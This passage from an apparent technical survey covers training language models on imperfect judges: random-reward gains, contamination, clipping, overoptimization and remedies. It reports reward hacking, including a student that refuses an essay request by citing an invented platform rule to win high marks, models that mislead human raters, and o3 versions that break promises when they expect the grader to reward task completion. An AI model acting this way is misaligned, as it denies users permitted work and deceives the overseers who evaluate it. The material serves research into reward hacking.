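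Another experiment trained the student on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward included partial credit of up to half a point, based on how much of the solution came before the first error, so that the student could learn even when every answer failed. Between 42% and 51% of groups had no correct answer, so partial credit was the only signal there. It made little difference to the final score, which was 75.7% with partial credit and 75.3% with the answer key alone.

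Replacing the answer key with the decision-trained judge, while keeping the partial credit, gave 74.1%. This judge was overconfident on hard problems, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32 instead of the answer key's 1. Training used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the smaller gap meant smaller updates. That may partly explain why this student learned more slowly.

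## Score gains that do not come from the judge

A student can improve while training on a judge's verdicts without learning anything from them. Training changes how the student lays out its answers, how much it repeats itself and which of its existing methods it uses, and any of these changes can raise a test score. A researcher can measure their effect by replacing the judge's verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts have a Youden's index of zero, so the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts no average progress, but in the best-known experiment of this kind the student gained 21 points.

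### Random rewards on MATH-500

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. The student solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The student's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the student tends to give | 24.1 |
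| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The figure for wrong answers is unreliable because Zhu and Kang found that many of those answers were right. The result for random rewards doesn't have this problem. Random rewards worked whether the student received one 70% or 0.1% of the time, though the speed varied. The gain also can't come from rewarding answers that happened to be correct, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and so punishes the other answers, which were correct just as often.

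Other student models responded differently. Two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Code can't be the only cause, though, because the reward for wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores when the researchers rewarded only answers without Python. The format reward stopped helping under that restriction. Training may also have reduced repetition, another weakness of this student.

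Much of the gain was available without any training. Making the untrained student begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text in the prompt raised it to 68.8%, two points below the score after training on random rewards. Other meaningless prompts didn't always help, but these gains suggest that the student's original score greatly understated what it could already do.

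### How clipping could strengthen a habit

Shao and colleagues propose that the training signal came from clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops any of them from changing the student too much. For each token, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the student wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

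If a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. If it has fallen by more than 20%, only a positive advantage still has an effect, pushing it back up. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average as long as the change stays within 20%. Outside that range, clipping leaves a net push back towards it.

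On balance, clipping favors what the student already tends to write. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, the downward push never applies, because the probability would have to exceed 1.02. The token can still fall below 0.68 and get pushed back up. A token that starts at 0.02 can easily leave its range of 0.016 to 0.024 in either direction, so either push can apply.

Whether strengthening a student's favored habit helps depends on the habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B favors writing code in its answers, which works well for it. One of the OLMo 2 models wrote code in 98% of its answers but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code, so strengthening its habit would do harm.

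When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, though some runs still reached high accuracy. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with the same student, which often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Its answers became more varied without clipping and less varied with it, so the gains don't seem to require the student to narrow its habits.

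They also calculate that clipping is too weak to matter, since it affected at most 0.2% of tokens and its contribution to the update was at most 1/17 the size of the rest. The runs without clipping are better evidence than this comparison of sizes, because the larger part of the update points in a random direction. If the part due to clipping always pointed the same way, its total effect would match that of random steps 17 times its size after about 290 updates.

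Random drift could explain gains without clipping. Updates shrink as a student becomes nearly certain of one approach, so a student that drifts into always writing code will tend to keep doing so. A student that starts out writing code 65% of the time is already closer to always than to never. Some runs would improve and others would get worse, so two teams with a handful of runs each could easily reach different conclusions.

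### Whether the student had seen the test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation, that the student's pretraining data contained the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

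A clean test used arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, generated from random numbers. Correct rewards steadily improved the same Qwen student on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains with five steps and even less with ten, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the student's performance.

Results on the AIME mathematics competition also support this. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which came out after the student model, no reward except the correct one added more than 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training on incorrect rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at completing truncated problems, but had no such effect on Llama or OLMo models.

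There is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorization caused the gain, because the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Long decimals leave little room to improve through better layout or choice of method. The correct reward also gave partial credit for near misses, while the random one was always 0 or 1.

Clipping is also part of this explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens memorized answers, whose tokens are nearly certain, but has little effect on ten-step arithmetic, where a typical token has a probability of about 0.5. But a token can also be nearly certain because the student is good at that kind of problem, so this argument doesn't distinguish memorization from skill.

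### Gains on problems the student had not seen

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make that separation. They argue that a student tolerates bad rewards if it can already do the task, and they measure this ability by how often at least one of several attempts is correct. They trained two students with a variant of GRPO and tested them on mathematics and logic. The Operation problems below come from a reasoning benchmark on which both students often succeeded within several attempts. When given truncated problems from that benchmark, neither student could complete any of them word for word. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles that were very hard for both students.

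| Student and test | Before | Correct | Random | Wrong answers | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
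| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Operation results are hard to explain by contamination. Even Llama, which random rewards made worse at mathematics, gained 8.8 points from them on Operation, more than half the gain from correct rewards. The pattern isn't perfect, since Qwen gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, where the theory predicts no gain. But correct rewards did best in every row, and their lead was by far the largest on the puzzles that the students could hardly solve at first.

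Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. In their experiments, random rewards improved a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from a stronger reasoning model, while a smaller Qwen model, probably contaminated too, gained much less. This suggests that contamination isn't enough on its own. It doesn't show that the gains can occur without contamination, because they report signs of it in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

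Chen and colleagues' theory has a similar gap. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, a perfect judge gives the correct answers a total reward of $n(G-n)/G$ above the group mean. Random rewards remove all of this on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong students are more likely to improve because they lose less, but strong students still lose the whole signal. The formula may explain why they fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

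*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination is not the only cause. They took successive versions of OLMo 2 7B, saved during its original training, and trained them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Before this training, the version from the end of the main pretraining stage solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, and training with random rewards added 4.3. A later version, also trained on a little high-quality, task-focused text, started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

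Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that average gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw so little effect in OLMo 2.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23% at any point. The student can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so it probably learned to apply skills it already had when it saw that instruction. Mao and colleagues accept that it could have learned nothing more than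 a more reliable way of producing answers.

These results are compatible if random rewards can only make the student more reliable at things it can already do, such as recalling a memorized answer, writing code or following an instruction. Contamination could then explain much of the gain on MATH-500, while gains elsewhere could occur without it. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

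### Controls for a claim about a weak judge

When a weak judge appears to train a student nearly as well as correct answers do, random rewards might have produced some of the same gain. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, using the student's own majority vote as the judge raised its score by 27.1 points, which is 93% of the 29.1 points gained with correct answers. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Subtracting that from both gains leaves 5.7 points for the vote and 7.7 for correct answers, or 74%. The subtraction is rough, since the two kinds of gain may overlap, but 74% is a fairer estimate of how much of the available information the vote supplied.

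The summary for the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such baselines and testing several model families. A fuller set of controls would look like this:

| Control | Expected result if the judge's verdicts are useful |
|---|---|
| Random labels | A much smaller gain than with the judge |
| Reversed labels | A loss, or at least a worse student than with random labels |
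| A reward for format alone | A smaller gain than with the judge |
| Several model families | Gains even in students that random rewards don't improve |
| Test questions newer than the student | The gain persists |
| Final scoring by something other than the judge | The gain persists |

To create a random-label control, a developer can shuffle the judge's scores among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the number of approvals and the spread of the scores the same, and removes only their connection with the answers. For preference pairs, the developer can flip a coin to choose which answer to mark as chosen. This control would have helped Afzali and colleagues interpret their result with a labeller that was barely better than chance.

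A single control run with random rewards isn't enough, given how much the runs by Mao and colleagues varied. Each run in the experiments by Shao and colleagues took about a day on eight graphics processors, so repeating every control is expensive. Developers should also compare the average scores for each kind of run, not the best scores. Choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, so even random rewards can appear to help if there are enough runs to choose from.

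Swapping the chosen and rejected answers, as Geng and colleagues did, shows whether the direction of the judge's verdicts matters, but it can't show that the judge recognizes quality. If a judge simply favors long answers, training on the reversed labels will make the student write shorter ones, and the student's score may well fall on a test that rewards length.

The format reward should cover anything the judge might be rewarding by accident, such as a boxed answer, a certain length or a lack of repetition. It also helps to try several prompts on the untrained student and use the best score as the baseline. If a new prompt alone produces most of the gain, training with the judge has added little to what the student could already do.

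A judge is easiest to test on students that gain nothing from random rewards, because less of their improvement could have come from anything other than the judge's verdicts. In the code experiment by Rad and colleagues, a judge that did no better than chance (a Youden's index of zero) barely improved the student, so most of the gain with better judges must have come from their verdicts.

Newly generated questions rule out gains from memorized answers, but the OLMo 2 results show that they don't rule out gains from format or habit. The random-label run is therefore still needed, even with a new test.

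It is safest to base the final score on known correct answers or blind comparisons by people. Using a second language model is better than reusing the judge, but the two may make the same errors. If both favor long answers, a student that has only learned to write more will appear to have improved.

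## When training exploits the judge's errors

A judge whose verdicts improve a student can become harmful if training continues long enough. Averaging over many verdicts removes the judge's random errors, but training also favors answers that score highly, whether they are good or the judge is wrong about them. As training optimizes harder for the score, the judge's errors account for more of the high scores. This is the start of overoptimization, and it causes the fifth premise of the argument for weak judges to fail.

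### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection shows the problem without any training. Suppose that true quality and the judge's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Picking the answer with the highest score then raises expected quality by

$$\rho\, m_N \text{ standard deviations}$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 answers, $m_N$ is 1.77, so a judge with a correlation of 0.3 raises quality by 0.53 standard deviations. That judge picks the better of two answers only about 60% of the time. More answers always help, though slowly, because $m_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

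A second judge scores quality perfectly, except that it gives a huge bonus to the one answer in a thousand that contains a certain phrase. The bonus varies widely in size and is unrelated to quality. This judge orders 99.9% of pairs correctly. The table shows how much each judge raises quality, in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from | Judge right on 60% of pairs | Judge right on 99.9% of pairs |
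|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.74 |
| 150 | 0.79 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

The phrase rarely appears among 16 answers, and the second judge is far better. It almost always appears among 5,000 answers, and the answer with the largest bonus wins even though it is no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when selection fails this way. They write the score as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, keep only answers that score above a threshold $t$, and raise $t$, which is much like best-of-N selection with a growing $N$. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

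Suppose the error is independent of quality. The average quality of the selected answers falls back to the overall average if quality has a finite mean, the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality:

$$\frac{t^p\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)} \to 0 \quad \text{for some } p>1$$

If the judge's error has a heavy tail, a very high score is nearly always due to one enormous error. If the tail is instead thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises.

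Training can still exploit thin-tailed errors if their size depends on the quality of the answer. For example, a judge might be exactly right about very good and very bad answers but erratic about middling ones. Strong selection then mostly yields middling answers that the judge has overrated, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 sequences from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and a search for unusual text with extreme scores found little. They didn't search everything a student could write, and other judges may behave differently. But if reward models generally have thin tails, something else must cause overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers the judge greatly overrates tend to be worse than average.

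### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the judgments of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then used these smaller models as judges for best-of-N selection and for PPO.

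The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original student by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer equally often and grows as they diverge. For best-of-N selection it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ for its square root, these formulas fit the change in true quality well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

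In both cases, $\alpha$ controls the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-N selection, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

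Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the judge's size, so a larger judge helped mainly by letting students train for longer before quality fell. More preference data also raised true quality and reduced overoptimization. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and going over the same data four times didn't help. A student five times as large gained less because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

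Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Random errors alone can't explain the decline, because if the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, true quality would rise more slowly than the judge's score but would never fall.

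### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a judge learns from $M$ comparisons and the student may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the gain in true quality is at most

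$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is a possible response to the prompt at hand. The reasoning resembles best-of-N selection. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers, so the most anyone can learn from it is which of those is best, and the expected best of $n$ normal draws grows as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

The limit rises slowly with more data. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests not letting $K$ grow much beyond $\ln(pM)$, since that can bring no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the judge's errors. Ten times as much data justifies increasing $K$ by about 2.3.

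In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its labels. The peak gain in true quality closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When the team instead drew the labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of them were wrong, but R² was still about 0.95. Those errors fell mostly on close pairs, where they do less harm.

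The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the fit suggests. With the smallest judge, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a student, and a student might have discovered new kinds of answer.

### Answers that persuade the judge

Students can also learn to exploit human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on reading questions and programming problems with known answers. The researchers trained a model with human feedback and paid experts to assess its answers from before and after training. They measured how often people approved wrong answers, using only questions that both versions got wrong so that any improvement in the model's ability wouldn't affect the comparison. On both tasks, training increased the model's ability to convince people it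 was right more than it increased its accuracy.

The same problem is severe with language model judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used GRPO to train three student models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, on rewards from these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

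Some judges gave a score straight away, while others reasoned first. Every student trained on a judge that scored straight away eventually did much worse with the reference judge, even though most got nearly full marks from the judge they trained on. A larger judge raised the peak reference score and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Results for the judges that reasoned first depended on how they had learned to reason. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement.

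| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Students' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising to very high levels |

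Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict how well a judge trained students. The last judge had the lowest agreement of the four, yet it seemed to train the best students.

The researchers read about 100 answers from a Llama student trained on that judge and found that it consistently used one strategy to fool the reference judge. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, cited an invented platform rule against such writing, and added a note praising its own refusal. The reference judge took the rule for a real one and gave the answer high marks. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn about the strategy didn't stop it from working.

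The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another student, trained on a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This student inserted false end-of-text markers and made-up requirements that its own answer met.

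Students trained against a judge that copied the reference judge's reasoning learned a more general form of cheating, probably because that judge had also copied the reference judge's weaknesses. Students of judges that had learned to reason without copying also got high scores from their own judges, but their tricks didn't fool the reference judge.

### Students that aim at the grader

A student can find its grader's mistakes by trial and error, but it might also learn to work out what the grader rewards. It could then exploit mistakes on tasks it has never trained on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

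A model that follows its grader's preferences usually behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions, since graders mostly reward the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each model version on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The difference in the two copies' behavior shows whose preference that version follows.

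On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. The difference between copies changed much less during training when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership. Later versions are therefore unlikely to be simply responding more strongly to any preference they read about.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

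| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A test of its willingness to falsify records gave a similar result. Good behavior under a watchful judge may therefore be weak evidence of how such a model behaves when it expects a different judge or none.

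These results come from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases but often failed for the model trained to please users. They also found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was far more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original. The difference between copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, which supports a link between exploiting a judge's errors and aiming at its approval.

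### Fixed labels and live judges

How easily a student can exploit a judge depends on whether it can influence which answers the judge scores. With a fixed preference dataset, the judge finishes scoring before training starts, so the student can't give it new answers to score. If one answer in a thousand contains the phrase that earns a huge bonus from the judge, a dataset of 1,000 pairs has about two such answers. DPO uses only the order of the answers in each pair, so the bonus produces at most one wrong label per pair, however large it is.

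With a live judge, the student can repeat the phrase after the judge rewards it. If one of eight answers in a group contains the phrase and the other seven score equally, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. The phrase becomes more common, so the judge rewards it more often. In this way, even an error on a rare answer, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found nearly harmless at first, can become harmful. The judge's Youden's index on the student's answers may then turn negative, in which case further training makes the student worse.

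Fixed data doesn't prevent overoptimization, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the quality of students trained with DPO and related methods also rises and then falls. They measured quality with GPT-4's comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. The student can't obtain new mistaken verdicts, but it can exaggerate a pattern in the old ones, as it did with the bold headings, and it gets no new verdicts that could correct this.

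Repeated relabelling falls between the two, because the student can exploit the judge's errors, but only once per round. Ye and colleagues used this method when they ran several rounds of DPO. Their results and those of Afzali and colleagues suggest that judging the student's new answers helps only if the judge is good at it. A competent judge can correct habits that would grow if the student trained on fixed data.

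A live judge can also stay reliable during a short run. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked their decision-trained judge against the answer key on all 25,600 answers the student wrote during 100 training steps. The gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed stable, and they saw no sign of exploitation. But mathematics answers are relatively easy to check, and the most successful deception Liu and colleagues saw emerged only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

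### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the student near the reference model. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. (This is the $\beta$ in DPO, not the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) Suppose the reference model gives one kind of overrated answer once in 10,000 times, and the judge scores it one point above all others.

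| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of overrated answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% |

A strong enough penalty keeps the error rare. But it would hold back an excellent answer just as much if that answer were equally rare and had the same score, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the score is accurate.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true quality that students reached at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the student exploited the judge's errors at every weight.

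If the scores have heavy tails, the penalty may fail completely. Suppose a score above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers, and one above 100,000 once in $10^{15}$. A student that gives the first kind of answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Giving the second kind 0.01% of the time raises the average as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0024. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Limiting scores to a fixed range prevents this, but overoptimization can still occur, as it did with the judges that Liu and colleagues used, which could give at most 9 points.

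Early stopping works if the developer knows when true quality peaks, but the developer can't tell this from the judge's score. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives only a rough idea of how long to train. It is safer to have experts regularly check a sample of the current student's answers. Using a second language model for these checks may not be enough. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge's scores rose fastest as the student perfected its deception, though anyone who read a few answers could have seen the problem.

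Ensembles combine several judges, for example by using the lowest score any of them gives. An answer is then overrated only if every judge overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers reporting that such methods reduce overoptimization, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles are limited by errors that the judges share, which are common among language model judges. Taking the lowest score removes the errors if three judges each overrate a different phrase, but not if they all overrate the same one.

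Retraining the judge on the student's latest answers deals with the cause more directly, because it corrects the judge on the answers that training has made common. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new judge for each, the final gain in true quality increases by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

where $\beta$ again governs the decline. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the return on each extra round falls quickly. The estimate assumes that every new judge is as good as the first was at the start.

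*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea on a benchmark with simulated human feedback. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round as the judges came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in quality also became smaller. This is the most encouraging evidence for any of the four remedies, but the remedy requires fresh labels from a source better than the judge, because a judge that labeled the new answers itself would repeat its mistakes.

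It also matters which version of the student each new round starts from. Restarting from the original student was reliable but limited how far training could go. Students that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better judge. A developer who plans to retrain the judge should therefore keep a copy of the original student.
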